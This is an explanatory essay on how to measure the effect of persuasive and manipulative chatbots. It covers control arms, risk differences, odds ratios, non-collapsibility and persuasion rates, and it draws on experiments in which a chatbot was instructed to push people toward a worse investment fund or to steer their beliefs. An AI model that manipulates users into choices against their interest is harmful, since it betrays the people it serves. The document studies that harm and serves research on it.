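Akbulut and colleagues used one-sided cards as their control, so an odds ratio near 1 means that the model did about as well as the cards and may still have influenced people. The cards also account for most of the variation in the odds ratio between topics. The share of people who strengthened their belief varied across topics by less than 10 percentage points after talking to the AI under explicit steering, and by 41 points after reading the cards. The odds ratio is much larger in finance than in health mainly because far fewer people strengthened their belief after reading the finance cards than after reading the health cards.

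Akbulut and colleagues' explanation, that the health cards were unusually appealing, fits the numbers, but the experiment can't confirm it. People who are asked about food supplements twice may tend to firm up their opinions whatever they read in between. A group that read nothing would have shown whether this was the case. Until someone tests such a group, the evidence supports King's statement that the AI was "least effective" on health only in the sense that its advantage over the cards was smallest there.

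Slanted text is still a sensible control for some purposes. A regulator deciding whether chatbots need stricter rules than leaflets or advertisements needs to know how much the conversation adds to the effect of a one-sided case. A comparison with a group that got no advice would measure both effects together. But the text has to be comparable to the conversation. In these experiments, people in the AI groups exchanged at least five messages with the model, which could answer their particular doubts but also gave them more to read. Giving the control group the transcript of another participant's conversation would come closer to isolating the effect of the exchange.

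### A human persuader

Salespeople and fraudsters already manipulate people, so comparing an AI with a human who has the same goal shows whether the AI adds to the existing danger.

In the fund experiment, untrained human advisers raised the share choosing the worse fund by 14.9 points compared with no advice, and the chatbot raised it by 14.4 points more than they did. An ordinary person with a small incentive could therefore have achieved about half of the chatbot's effect. The chatbot's lead over people who reported working as financial advisers was smaller, at about 4 points, although that comparison comes from a smaller trial.

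When AI is compared with humans, the result depends heavily on who the humans are, how much they stand to gain and how hard they try. The measured difference can also be zero when the AI has a real effect. In a fundraising experiment by Niu, Wang and colleagues, *AI helps until you say it does*, letters written by AI and letters written by people increased donations by similar amounts. A study that compared only the two kinds of letter would have found almost no uplift from AI.

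A small uplift over humans is also limited reassurance because it describes the effect of a single conversation. Greubel and colleagues point out that a chatbot can serve many customers at low cost, which may magnify existing conflicts of interest. A bank that could afford human advisers for only a tenth of its customers could give every customer a chatbot. Even if the chatbot were no more persuasive than the advisers, ten times as many people would hear the sales pitch.

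### Running two control arms

How much a second control arm adds depends partly on whether ordinary advice changes the choice. Such advice had no clear effect in a recent experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants were entered in a lottery for £97 and were asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The advisers had no particular option to promote.

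| Advice | Average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Human | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| None | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Taken at face value, this means a researcher studying an AI instructed to discourage donations could use any of the three groups as a control and get a similar uplift.

However, the evidence that the groups gave similar amounts is weak to moderate. It is weakest for AI advice against no advice, where the data were only 2.4 times as likely if advice made no difference as if it did. A rough calculation from the reported test gives a 95% interval of about £10 less to £1 more with AI advice, which could therefore still have reduced giving substantially. Also, only people who received advice stated how much they planned to give before making their final decision. Stating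 a plan may itself affect generosity, which would distort the comparison with no advice but not the one between AI and human advisers.

The conversations suggest why donations differed so little. When the advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.7 on average and the humans £35.9. The AI explicitly or implicitly endorsed what the person was already planning to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for humans. Advice that mostly approves existing plans is unlikely to change the average donation. An AI with a target would behave differently, so the result is evidence about neutral advice as a control, not about the power of manipulation. The result also doesn't rule out an effect of human advice on generosity. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (Babin and Chauhan, 2026) found that human advice raised players' contributions to a shared pot by 19% in experiments with economic games.

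Maier and colleagues also found that only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed that they had, although the researchers had promised them that there was no deception. The main results held without the doubters, but in a study where trust in machines matters, a human arm would be a poor comparison if many of the people in it thought they were talking to a machine. Participants also rated the AI's advice as far more convincing than the humans', but the study detected no difference in what they gave, so asking people how persuasive an adviser was cannot replace a control arm.

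For studies of harm, the most informative pair of comparisons is a group that gets no advice and a group that uses the same model with an ordinary instruction to help. The first shows whether manipulated people end up worse off than they would have alone, the second isolates the effect of the instruction to manipulate, and the difference between the two comparison groups measures the help withheld. Greubel and colleagues came close to this design, but their comparison chatbot promoted the better fund instead of simply answering questions. Sabour and colleagues included a helpful AI but no group without advice. Other pairs suit other purposes. Walter (2026), for example, compared a chatbot meant to reduce political polarization with a neutral chatbot in one experiment, to test whether the persuasive content matters, and with human persuaders and static text in another, to test whether AI delivers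 that content better.

Adding a second control arm means paying for more participants or accepting less precise estimates. If researchers divide the same number of participants equally among three groups instead of two, the margin of error on each comparison grows by about 22%. That loss of precision is modest given that the choice of control can change the result from 29 points to 53. Researchers with several control arms may also be tempted to put the most striking uplift in the headline. They can guard against this by naming the main comparison before collecting data and publishing the error rate in every arm.

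## Differences, risk ratios and odds ratios

Once researchers know what share of each group made the target choice, they still have to decide how to compare the shares. The risk difference is p1 − p0, in percentage points. The risk ratio is p1 divided by p0. The odds ratio compares odds, meaning the share of people who did something divided by the share who did not. ("Risk" comes from medicine, and here it means the share of people with an outcome, whether good or bad.)

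In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, 65.6% of people chose the worse fund after the chatbot promoted it and 34.4% did not, so the odds were 65.6/34.4, or 1.91. Among people without advice, they were 36.3/63.7, or 0.57. Dividing 1.91 by 0.57 gives an odds ratio of 3.35. The next table shows each measure for both versions of the chatbot, calculated from the published shares:

| Measure | Formula | Promoting the worse fund (36.3% → 65.6%) | Promoting the better fund (63.7% → 87.2%) |
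|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | p1 − p0 | 29.3 points | 23.5 points |
| Risk ratio | p1 / p0 | 1.81 | 1.37 |
| Odds ratio | [p1/(1 − p1)] / [p0/(1 − p0)] | 3.35 | 3.88 |

The chatbot had more influence when it promoted the worse fund, as measured by the difference and the risk ratio, but the odds ratio shows more influence when it promoted the better one. Someone could therefore quote the first two rows if they believe that AI misleads people more easily than it helps them, or the last row if they believe that truth has the advantage.

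The data don't show which effect is larger under any of the measures. The two differences are 5.8 points apart, but by a rough calculation the margin of error on that gap is about 13 points, partly because both effects are measured against the same 300 unadvised people. The odds ratios are also too close to separate. Even if a much larger experiment found the same shares, the answer would still depend on the measure.

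### Limited room for an effect

The maximum risk difference depends on how many people would make the promoted choice anyway. If 63.7% of people choose the better fund unaided, persuasion can raise that share by at most 36.3 percentage points, whereas persuasion toward the worse fund can raise its share by up to 63.7.

The ceiling matters more in some subgroups. Provider B is better for people who invest at least 67 units per period, and 87.7% of them chose it without advice. The chatbot could raise that share by at most 12.3 points, and it raised it by 7.3. Provider A is better for people who invest less, but only 28.1% of them chose it without advice. The chatbot could raise that share by up to 71.9 points, and it raised it by 46.3. The second effect is about six times as large in percentage points, but the chatbot won over a similar fraction of the people who would otherwise have chosen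 the worse provider (59% and 64%). The persuasion rate is based on this kind of fraction.

The risk ratio also has an upper limit. When 87.7% of people make the target choice unaided, the ratio can't exceed 100/87.7, or about 1.14. The odds ratio has no upper limit, because the odds grow without bound as the share making the target choice approaches 100%.

The subgroups also cast doubt on the contest between truth and falsehood. These figures are again calculations from the published shares:

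| Amount invested | Provider promoted | Chose it without advice | Chose it after the chatbot | Difference (points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 66 units | A (better) | 28.1% | 74.4% | 46.3 | 2.65 | 7.44 |
| Up to 66 units | B (worse) | 71.9% | 84.2% | 12.3 | 1.17 | 2.08 |
| 67 units or more | A (worse) | 12.3% | 51.6% | 39.3 | 4.20 | 7.60 |
| 67 units or more | B (better) | 87.7% | 95.0% | 7.3 | 1.08 | 2.66 |

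The chatbot had a large effect when it promoted provider A and a small effect when it promoted B, whether the promoted fund was the better or the worse one. Most people in both subgroups already preferred B, and Greubel and colleagues suggest that they may have chosen the lower management fee as a rule of thumb. Whichever measure is used, the chatbot was more effective with smaller investors when it promoted the better fund, and with larger investors when it promoted the worse one. The overall comparison between promoting the better fund and promoting the worse one therefore depends on the mix of smaller and larger investors, as well as on the measure.

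### Counting mistakes or counting good choices

A study of harm can count either the people who chose badly or the people who chose well. Switching between the two changes only the sign of the risk difference. For example, the chatbot that promoted the better fund raised good choices by 23.5 percentage points and lowered mistakes by the same amount.

The same result gives two different risk ratios, depending on whether you count good choices or mistakes. Good choices rose from 63.7% to 87.2%, and mistakes fell from 36.3% to 12.8%. The risk ratio is 1.37 for good choices and 0.35 for mistakes, so a company could truthfully advertise either 37% more good choices or 65% fewer mistakes.

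Changing which outcome is counted can reverse a ranking. If a researcher counts mistakes in both conditions, the chatbot that promoted the worse fund multiplied them by 1.81, while the one that promoted the better fund divided them by 2.84. Promoting the better fund then appears to have the larger effect. The risk ratios in the first table gave the opposite ranking because they counted choices of the promoted fund, which were mistakes in one column and good choices in the other.

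The odds ratio avoids this problem because it already contains both risk ratios. It equals the risk ratio for making the target choice divided by the risk ratio for not making it:

OR = (p1/p0) / [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]

For the better fund, the odds ratio is 1.37/0.35, or about 3.9. If the researcher counts mistakes instead, the two parts swap places and the odds ratio becomes 1/3.88, or 0.26. The effect is equally strong but in the opposite direction.

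### Odds that readers take for probabilities

The same formula shows why odds ratios sound so large. When an AI makes the target choice more common, it also makes the alternative less common, and the odds ratio combines the two changes. The odds ratio is therefore always further from 1 than the risk ratio, unless the AI has no effect.

The odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal when the outcome is rare. If a chatbot raises the share of people who send money to a fraudster from 1% to 2%, the risk ratio is 2 and the odds ratio is 2.02. Most persuasion experiments study common outcomes, for which the two ratios differ widely. In the finance experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, 49.1% of the AI group strengthened their belief under explicit steering, against 16.8% of those who read the cards. The odds ratio was 4.76, but the risk ratio was only 2.9.

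Reporting the percentage in each group prevents most misunderstandings. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* tested articles written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Agreement with the propaganda's main claim was 24.4% among people who read no article on the topic, 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4% among those who read the original propaganda. The paper describes the original's effect as a rise of 23 percentage points and as nearly a doubling. The odds ratio for the same effect is 2.8, which means the odds of agreeing nearly tripled, but a headline about tripling would have misled most readers.

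### GPT-4 in debates

A well-known study of AI persuasion shows what can happen when other people report a paper's odds ratio. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for a randomly assigned side against either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents, both human and AI, received personal information about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation.

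Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers reversed the scale where necessary so that a higher number always meant a view closer to the opponent's. They chose a model based on odds because the five answers are in order but not necessarily equally far apart. The step from "neutral" to "agree" may be bigger or smaller than the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". At each point on the scale, the model compares the odds of ending above that point, adjusting for participants' initial ratings.

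The control arm debated a human who had no personal information. Compared with them, people who debated GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of ending closer to their opponent's view, an odds ratio of 1.812. The 95% confidence interval runs from 26.0% to 160.7% higher. How much this changes the probability depends on the baseline:

| Share above a given point in the control arm | Share with an odds ratio of 1.812 | Increase in probability |
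|---|---|---|
| 20% | 31.2% | 56% |
| 50% | 64.4% | 29% |
| 80% | 87.9% | 10% |

An 81.2% increase in probability would be impossible in the last row, because it would take the share to 145%.

The paper also reports, in plainer language, that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, excluding cases in which it and the human were equally persuasive. This matches the odds ratio rewritten as a probability, 1.812/(1 + 1.812) = 0.644. If 20% of the control group and 31.2% of the GPT-4 group end up agreeing with their opponent, as in the first row of the table, and we pair one random person from each group, both or neither will agree with their opponent in about 61% of pairs. Only the person who debated GPT-4 will agree in about 25% of pairs, and only the person who debated a human in about 14%. GPT-4 is therefore ahead in 64.4% of the pairs in which only one person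 agrees, but in only about a quarter of all pairs.

Both numbers changed meaning as other people repeated them. The preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), used a smaller sample and put the increase in odds at 81.7%. An article from the researchers' own university, EPFL's *AI’s new power of persuasion*, correctly reported the result as higher odds, but it also quotes one of them on "the 82% number" without mentioning odds. The University of Groningen's *researcher the persuasion engine* page reported that people were 81.7% "more likely" to increase their agreement, which treats odds as probability.

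A press release and a headline also misreported the 64.4%. The publisher's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, first states that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time, without mentioning ties. It later states that GPT-4 was "64.4% more persuasive", a different claim that the study does not support. The headline of eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying': AI Wins 64% of Online Arguments Compared to Humans* also omits the ties, though the article limits the figure to debates with clear results.

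Two other results in the paper make the size of the effect clearer. In a simpler analysis that treats the five answers as equally spaced, GPT-4 with personal information moved people 0.36 points further towards its side than human opponents did (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.60), which is 9% of the length of the scale. Participants also tended to move away from their opponent's view in every condition except GPT-4 with personal information, so part of its advantage over human debaters came from not pushing people away from its side.

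Personal information may not have been the reason for the advantage. GPT-4 without it had 21.9% higher odds than the human control, a result that chance could easily explain. GPT-4's odds with personal information were 1.49 times its odds without it (1.812/1.219). The original article reported this difference as statistically significant. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error and reported that the difference was not significant (P = 0.07).

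### An odds ratio that shrinks when groups are combined

The odds ratio is non-collapsible, which means that the odds ratio for a whole population need not be an average of the odds ratios for its parts. Suppose an experiment includes two groups of equal size, one careful and one careless, and randomly assigns half of each group to a manipulative chatbot.

| Group | Mistakes without the AI | Mistakes with the AI | Difference (points) | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
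|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10% | 50% | 40 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| Careless | 50% | 90% | 40 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| **Everyone** | **30%** | **70%** | **40** | **2.3** | **5.4** |

The AI raises the odds of a mistake from 1/9 to 1 in the careful group and from 1 to 9 in the careless group, so the odds ratio is 9 in both. Together, the groups make mistakes 30% of the time without the AI and 70% with it. Their combined odds go from 3/7 to 7/3, which gives an odds ratio of (7/3)/(3/7) = 49/9, or about 5.4.

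The odds ratio is smaller for the two groups combined than for each group separately because of the shape of the odds scale. A rise of 40 points multiplies the odds by the least when it is centred on 50%, as the combined rise from 30% to 70% is. In each separate group, the same rise starts or ends close to 0% or 100%, where a small change in the share produces a large proportional change in the odds. Each arm contains equal numbers of careful and careless people, so the difference is not due to confounding, in which the people who met the AI differ from those who did not.

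The overall difference is the plain average of the two groups' differences. The overall risk ratio is also an average of the two groups' risk ratios, weighted by the mistakes each group makes without the AI: (10 × 5.0 + 50 × 1.8)/60 = 2.3. *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* (Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki, 2016) derives general weights of this kind for the risk difference and the risk ratio, and shows that none exist for the odds ratio.

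*Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022) shows that the problem gets worse the more the groups differ. If the careless group made mistakes 90% of the time unaided, an odds ratio of 9 would raise that to 98.8%, but the odds ratio for the groups combined would be only 2.9.

This matters whenever researchers adjust their results for participants' characteristics. For this chatbot, a study that adjusts for carefulness would report an odds ratio of 9, and one that does not would report 5.4. Both would be correct because they are different estimands. The adjusted figure compares equally careful people, while the unadjusted figure compares the two arms as a whole. A reader who saw the two numbers in separate papers might conclude that one chatbot was far more manipulative than the other.

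Odds ratios also undermine a common check for confounding. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) notes that students of epidemiology often learn to detect confounding by seeing whether an estimate changes after adjustment, but an odds ratio can change after adjustment even in a perfectly randomized experiment. With differences, a change is easier to interpret. When Greubel and colleagues adjusted for age, education, financial literacy and other characteristics, the effect of promoting the worse fund went from 29.3 to 30.2 points, and the effect of promoting the better one from 23.6 to 21.6. These small shifts reflect chance differences between the groups, which adjustment is meant to correct.

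The odds ratios from the GPT-4 debates and the Google DeepMind experiments are not directly comparable because they differ in outcome, control arm and statistical adjustment. Salvi and colleagues' figure adjusts for each person's opinion before the debate, which probably predicts the final opinion well. The 4.76 from Google DeepMind's finance experiments matches the odds ratio calculated from the raw counts.

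### Why researchers still use odds ratios

Predictions made with an odds ratio always fall between 0% and 100%. Suppose 80% of a bank's customers already choose the worse fund, and the bank wants to predict what the percentage would be if they used the chatbot that promotes it. Adding the risk difference of 29.3 points gives 109%, and multiplying by the risk ratio of 1.81 gives 145%. Applying the odds ratio of 3.35 gives 93%. That prediction may still be wrong, because no measure is guaranteed to stay the same from one population to another.

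Odds ratios suit regression, the standard method for adjusting results. Logistic regression, the usual form for yes-or-no outcomes, models the logarithm of the odds. This keeps its predicted probabilities between 0% and 100% and makes its results easy to express as odds ratios.

The strongest practical argument concerns investigations that begin with the outcome. Suppose 1,000 bank customers used the chatbot that promoted the worse fund and 1,000 had no advice, with the same results as in the experiment. An investigator examines the file of everyone who bought the worse fund but only one in ten of the files of those who bought the better one:

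| | Worse fund | Better fund (one file in ten) | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the chatbot | 656 | 34.4 | 95.0% |
| No advice | 363 | 63.7 | 85.1% |

The apparent difference is 10 points instead of 29, and the apparent risk ratio is 1.12 instead of 1.81. The odds ratio is still (656/34.4)/(363/63.7) = 3.35, because the one-in-ten sampling affects both rows equally and cancels out. Epidemiologists call this a case-control study, and *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) shows when such data can yield sound odds ratios. Investigators of real harm from chatbots may well have to start from complaints. Sampling this way would not correct for any differences between customers who choose to use a chatbot and those who don't.

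*The role of the geometric mean in case-control studies* (2022) proposes repairing non-collapsibility by averaging the odds with a geometric mean. In the invented example, the average odds are the square root of 1/9 × 1, which is 1/3, without the AI and the square root of 1 × 9, which is 3, with it. Their ratio is 9, the same as in each group. However, the averaged odds no longer reflect the number of people affected. Odds of 1/3 and 3 correspond to error rates of 25% and 75%, but the actual rates are 30% and 70%.

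Researchers who run experiments can use logistic regression without making the odds ratio their main result. They can fit the model and then use it to predict each participant's probability of a mistake, once as if everyone had met the AI and once as if nobody had. Averaging each set of predictions gives adjusted error rates, which in the invented example are 70% and 30%, a difference of 40 points. The model used for the GPT-4 debates could likewise predict the share of people at each point on the scale. *Regression and Causality* (2020) goes further and recommends that most questions about a whole population be answered with another kind of regression, which produces risk ratios directly.

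Predicted probabilities are less useful in a case-control study, because researchers can't calculate them without knowing what fraction of cases and of controls they sampled. Experiments don't have this problem, so a paper that reports only an odds ratio from an experiment leaves out information its researchers had.

### "More than 3x" as effective as fundraisers

Ratios can also mislead when they compare two effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI models competed against ordinary people, world championship debaters and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

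The first three experiments measured people's average agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. AI moved opinions 5.9 points further than the canvassers and 6.0 points further than the debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' typing speed and message length, it did about as well as debaters who had received coaching. The paper reports these differences in percentage points, but they are differences in average ratings, not risk differences. An average shift of 6 points could come from many people moving slightly or from a few people changing their minds completely.

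In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, to a canvasser or, in the control arm, to an AI about an unrelated topic. The researchers told the persuading AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, so this tested persuasion, not manipulation. The paper's summary describes the AI as "more than 3x more effective" than the canvassers.

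| Comparison | Difference in average donation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI against control | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers against control | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |
| AI against canvassers | 14.7p | 11.3p to 18.1p |

The claim comes from dividing the AI's increase over the control group, 21.3p, by the canvassers' increase, 6.6p, which gives 3.2. It does not mean that people gave three times as much after talking to the AI. If the control group gave 40p on average, for instance, the averages would be about 61p with the AI and 47p with the canvassers, or 1.3 times as much. Nor did three times as many people donate. The share who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, which is a risk difference.

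The ratio is also much less certain than the difference. The canvassers' effect might have been as small as 1.5p, so a rough calculation from the published intervals puts the ratio between about 2 and 12. The difference is 14.7p, plus or minus 3.4p. For a charity deciding whether to use the AI, the difference is the more useful figure. It amounts to about £147 more per 1,000 conversations, though the people in the study had been handed the money minutes earlier.

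The ratio between two effects can grow while the difference between them shrinks. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the first three experiments for their opinions again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The ratio of the AI's effect to the humans' had risen from 1.8 to almost 5, while the difference had fallen from 5.6 points to 1.5. The human effect, which is the denominator of the ratio, was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received a new £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave.

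## The persuasion rate

The persuasion rate is the share of people a chatbot wins over, out of those who would not have made the target choice without it. The economists DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced the measure in 2007 to study Fox News, and their version also adjusts for how many people watched the channel.

In the notation of potential outcomes, Jun and Lee define the persuasion rate as

θ = P(Y(1) = 1 | Y(0) = 0)

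The persuasion rate is the probability that a person makes the target choice with the AI, given that they would not make it without the AI. This condition excludes people who would make the target choice anyway.

Jun and Lee prove that p0 and p1 are enough to calculate it under the "no backlash" condition, which is that the AI turns nobody away from the target choice. The derivation has four steps:

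1. By the definition of a conditional probability, θ is the share of people who make the target choice only with the AI, divided by the share who do not make it without the AI.
2. The denominator is 1 − p0, because random assignment makes the control arm a fair sample of what everyone would do without the AI.
3. The numerator is the "moved towards" share. People who choose the target with the AI either moved towards it or would always choose it, so the numerator is p1 minus the "always" share.
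4. People who choose the target without the AI either always choose it or would move away from it after meeting the AI. If the AI turns nobody away, the "always" share is simply p0.

The result is

θ = (p1 − p0) / (1 − p0)

In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, 36.3 of every 100 people chose the worse fund without advice, leaving 63.7 whom a chatbot could mislead. The chatbot that promoted the worse fund raised the number choosing it by 29.3, so its persuasion rate was 29.3/63.7, or 46%. The chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the number choosing that one by 23.5 out of a possible 36.3, or 65%. The table also includes the untrained human advisers. Its last column gives the range of possible rates, allowing for the chance that the AI or adviser turned some people away from the promoted fund.

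| Adviser | Fund promoted | Persuasion rate | Range if some people turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | worse | 46% | 46% to 100% |
| Human | worse | 23% | 23% to 80% |
| Chatbot | better | 65% | 65% to 100% |
| Human | better | 45% | 45% to 100% |

By this measure, the chatbot was more effective when it promoted the better fund, among both smaller and larger investors. The 19-point gap has a margin of error of about 17 points by a rough calculation, and it depends on the assumption that nobody turned away.

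Like every measure of uplift, the persuasion rate changes with the control arm. If customers would otherwise have talked to a human promoting the worse fund, the chatbot's rate is 14.4/48.8, or 30%. If they would otherwise have used the chatbot that promoted the better fund, the rate is 52.8/87.2, or 61%. The bookshop chatbot told to persuade has a rate of (61.2 − 22.4)/(100 − 22.4), or 50%, when the control arm is the search engine.

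### People who react against the AI

People can turn away from the target for reasons other than distrust of a sales pitch. The chatbot in the fund experiment mentioned the fees in most of its conversations, and a customer who was about to pick the worse fund could have used that information to work out which was better. Some people also guess, and may pick a different fund the second time by chance.

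Evidence about suspicion is mixed. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a conversation with ChatGPT persuaded people less if they had first read a warning that it may be politically biased. The researchers then searched the transcripts for signs of low effort, dismissiveness and counterargument. In the fund experiment, by contrast, telling people that their bank might profit from their choice barely changed the chatbot's influence. Neither result settles whether the assumption holds. A weaker average effect may mean that suspicious people did not change their minds, which the assumption allows, and an unchanged average can hide movements in both directions.

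Researchers who doubt the assumption can still calculate a range. Let m be the share of people the AI moved towards the target and b the share it moved away. The experiment reveals only the difference between them:

m − b = p1 − p0

Neither share can be negative, so m is at least p1 − p0 and at least zero. Everyone who moved towards the target ends up choosing it, so m is at most p1. None of these people would have chosen it alone, so m is also at most 1 − p0. Dividing by 1 − p0 gives the range for the persuasion rate:

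max(0, (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0)) ≤ θ ≤ min(1, p1/(1 − p0))

Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, show that the two rates alone cannot narrow this range any further.

For the chatbot that promoted the worse fund, the persuasion rate could be anywhere from 46% to 100%. A rate of 100% would mean that the chatbot misled all 63.7 of the people in every 100 who would have chosen well, while pushing 34.4 of the 36.3 who would have chosen badly to the better fund. That is far-fetched, but it is consistent with the two rates. The usual formula therefore gives a lower bound on the share of people the AI won over. It doesn't measure how many people the AI turned the other way, which here could be from none to 34.4 in every 100.

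A small amount of backlash would raise the persuasion rate modestly. If the chatbot put off 5 people in every 100, it must have won over 34.3 to produce the same result, and the persuasion rate would be 54% instead of 46%.

Information about the participants can narrow the range, as Kallus showed for the share of people harmed. In the fund experiment, the amount invested is suitable because participants fixed it before they saw the exact fees or received any advice. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 12.3% chose the worse fund unaided and 51.6% chose it after the chatbot promoted it. Of the 87.7 in every 100 who would have chosen well unaided, the chatbot could have persuaded at most 51.6, or 59%. The persuasion rate in this group therefore lies between 45% and 59%. Among smaller investors, it lies between 44% and 100%.

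The published shares imply that about 40% of the unadvised participants were smaller investors. Combining the groups in that proportion gives an overall persuasion rate between about 45% and 66%, ignoring chance error. The lower end is slightly below 46% because the two arms had slightly different mixes of investors. Grouping participants by their answers to one question asked before the advice also lowers the maximum number of people the chatbot could have put off, from 34 in every 100 to about 14.

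Jun and Lee show what to do when no such information is available. They estimate how often the US Supreme Court's 1905 ruling upholding compulsory smallpox vaccination provoked anti-vaccine content in newspaper articles that would otherwise have had none. Because the ruling may also have made some articles friendlier to vaccination, they present the formula's result as a minimum, which is 6.3% by one method and 14.3% by another.

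The assumption that nobody is "turned away" is also harder to defend when the control group sees persuasive material too. In the Google DeepMind experiments, "turned away" would include anyone whom the one-sided cards would have convinced and the chatbot did not, even if that person felt no resistance to the chatbot. Some people probably respond better to text. For the finance experiments with explicit steering, the formula gives a persuasion rate of 39%, and the range without the assumption is 39% to 59%. For health, the formula gives 2% and the range is 2% to 100%. The health result could mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards with anyone, or that it convinced quite different people from those the cards would have convinced.

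### Working backwards from a choice

A bank that receives complaints has to start from customers who have already chosen badly. Jun and Lee call the share of such choices that the AI caused the backward persuasion rate:

P(Y(0) = 0 | Y(1) = 1)

The backward rate divides the same numerator, the share of people the AI moved towards the target, by the share of people who made the target choice after interacting with the AI. If the AI moved nobody away from the target, this rate is (p1 − p0)/p1.

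In the fund experiment, the backward rate is 29.3/65.6, or 45%. Of every 100 people who chose the worse fund after the chatbot promoted it, about 45 did so because of the chatbot and the other 55 would have chosen it anyway. The backward rate is close to the forward rate of 46% only by coincidence. When the chatbot promoted the better fund, the forward rate was 65% and the backward rate was 27%.

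The forward and backward persuasion rates differ most when the harm is rare. If a chatbot raises the share of people who send money to a fraudster from 1% to 2%, its forward rate is about 1%, which is the share it deceives among people who would otherwise have kept their money. Its backward rate is 50%, which is the share of victims who sent money because of the chatbot.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, connect the backward rate, or probability of necessity, to a legal rule of thumb. Courts have often required a risk ratio above 2 before accepting that an exposure more probably than not caused a harm. The formula (p1 − p0)/p1 equals 1 − 1/(risk ratio), so it exceeds 50% whenever the risk ratio exceeds 2. Tian and Pearl show that the courts' rule is conservative, because the formula gives only a lower bound on the probability of necessity if the exposure protects some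 people. The upper bound is (1 − p0)/p1, or 100% if that is smaller.

In the fund experiment, the range is 45% to 97%. The risk ratio was 1.81, so a customer who relied on the rule would narrowly lose, even though the chatbot could have caused most of the bad choices.

The answer also depends on what the court knows about the customer. Among people who invested 67 units or more, the backward rate was 39.3/51.6, or 76%. Among smaller investors it was 12.3/84.2, or 15%, because most of them would have picked that fund anyway. Yet the chatbot changed the choices of almost the same share of people in both groups who would otherwise have chosen well. A low backward rate can therefore mean that the mistake was already common, so a company should not cite it as evidence that its chatbot is unpersuasive.

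Outside an experiment, people decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot, so comparing users with non-users may give the wrong rate. Suppose half of a bank's customers use its chatbot, and 60% of users and 30% of non-users choose the worse fund. By the formula, the backward rate is (60 − 30)/60, or 50%. Now suppose an experiment shows that only 25% of all customers would choose that fund if nobody had the chatbot. Since 30% of non-users choose it, only 20% of users would have chosen it without the chatbot. The backward rate among users is then (60 − 20)/60, or 67%. Tian and Pearl derive the general correction, which requires both experimental and observational data.

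The same combination of data offers a partial check on the assumption that nobody turns away. If the assumption holds, the error rate among the bank's customers, some of whom use the chatbot, must lie between the rate if nobody used it and the rate if everyone did. Tian and Pearl point out that a rate outside these limits means either that the assumption is wrong or that the people in the experiment differ from the bank's customers. The rate could still fall within the limits if the assumption were wrong.

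### The same formula in other fields

Insecticide researchers used the persuasion formula long before economists did. Some insects in a trial die without any spray, so the death rate among sprayed insects overstates what the spray does, much as a raw success rate overstates the effect of an AI. Abbott (1925), in *A method of computing the effectiveness of an insecticide*, proposed a correction that entomologists still use:

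corrected mortality = (T − C) / (100 − C) × 100

T is the percentage of treated insects that die, and C is the percentage of untreated insects that die. If 10% die without the spray and 73% die with it, then for every 100 insects sprayed, the spray killed 63 of the 90 that would have lived, or 70%.

Entomologists limit their reliance on the correction when many control insects die. *Laboratory evaluation of the efficacy of deltamethrin-laced attractive toxic sugar bait formulation* describes tests of poisoned sugar on caged mosquitoes. The researchers applied Abbott's formula when between 5% and 20% of the control mosquitoes died. If more than 20% died, they discarded the test and repeated it. The fund experiment, with a baseline error rate of 36.3%, would fail that standard. Many deaths among untreated mosquitoes suggest a problem with the insects or the cage, whereas people may make many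 unaided mistakes just because a financial choice is hard. But in both cases, a high baseline leaves fewer subjects in whom an effect of the treatment can be observed.

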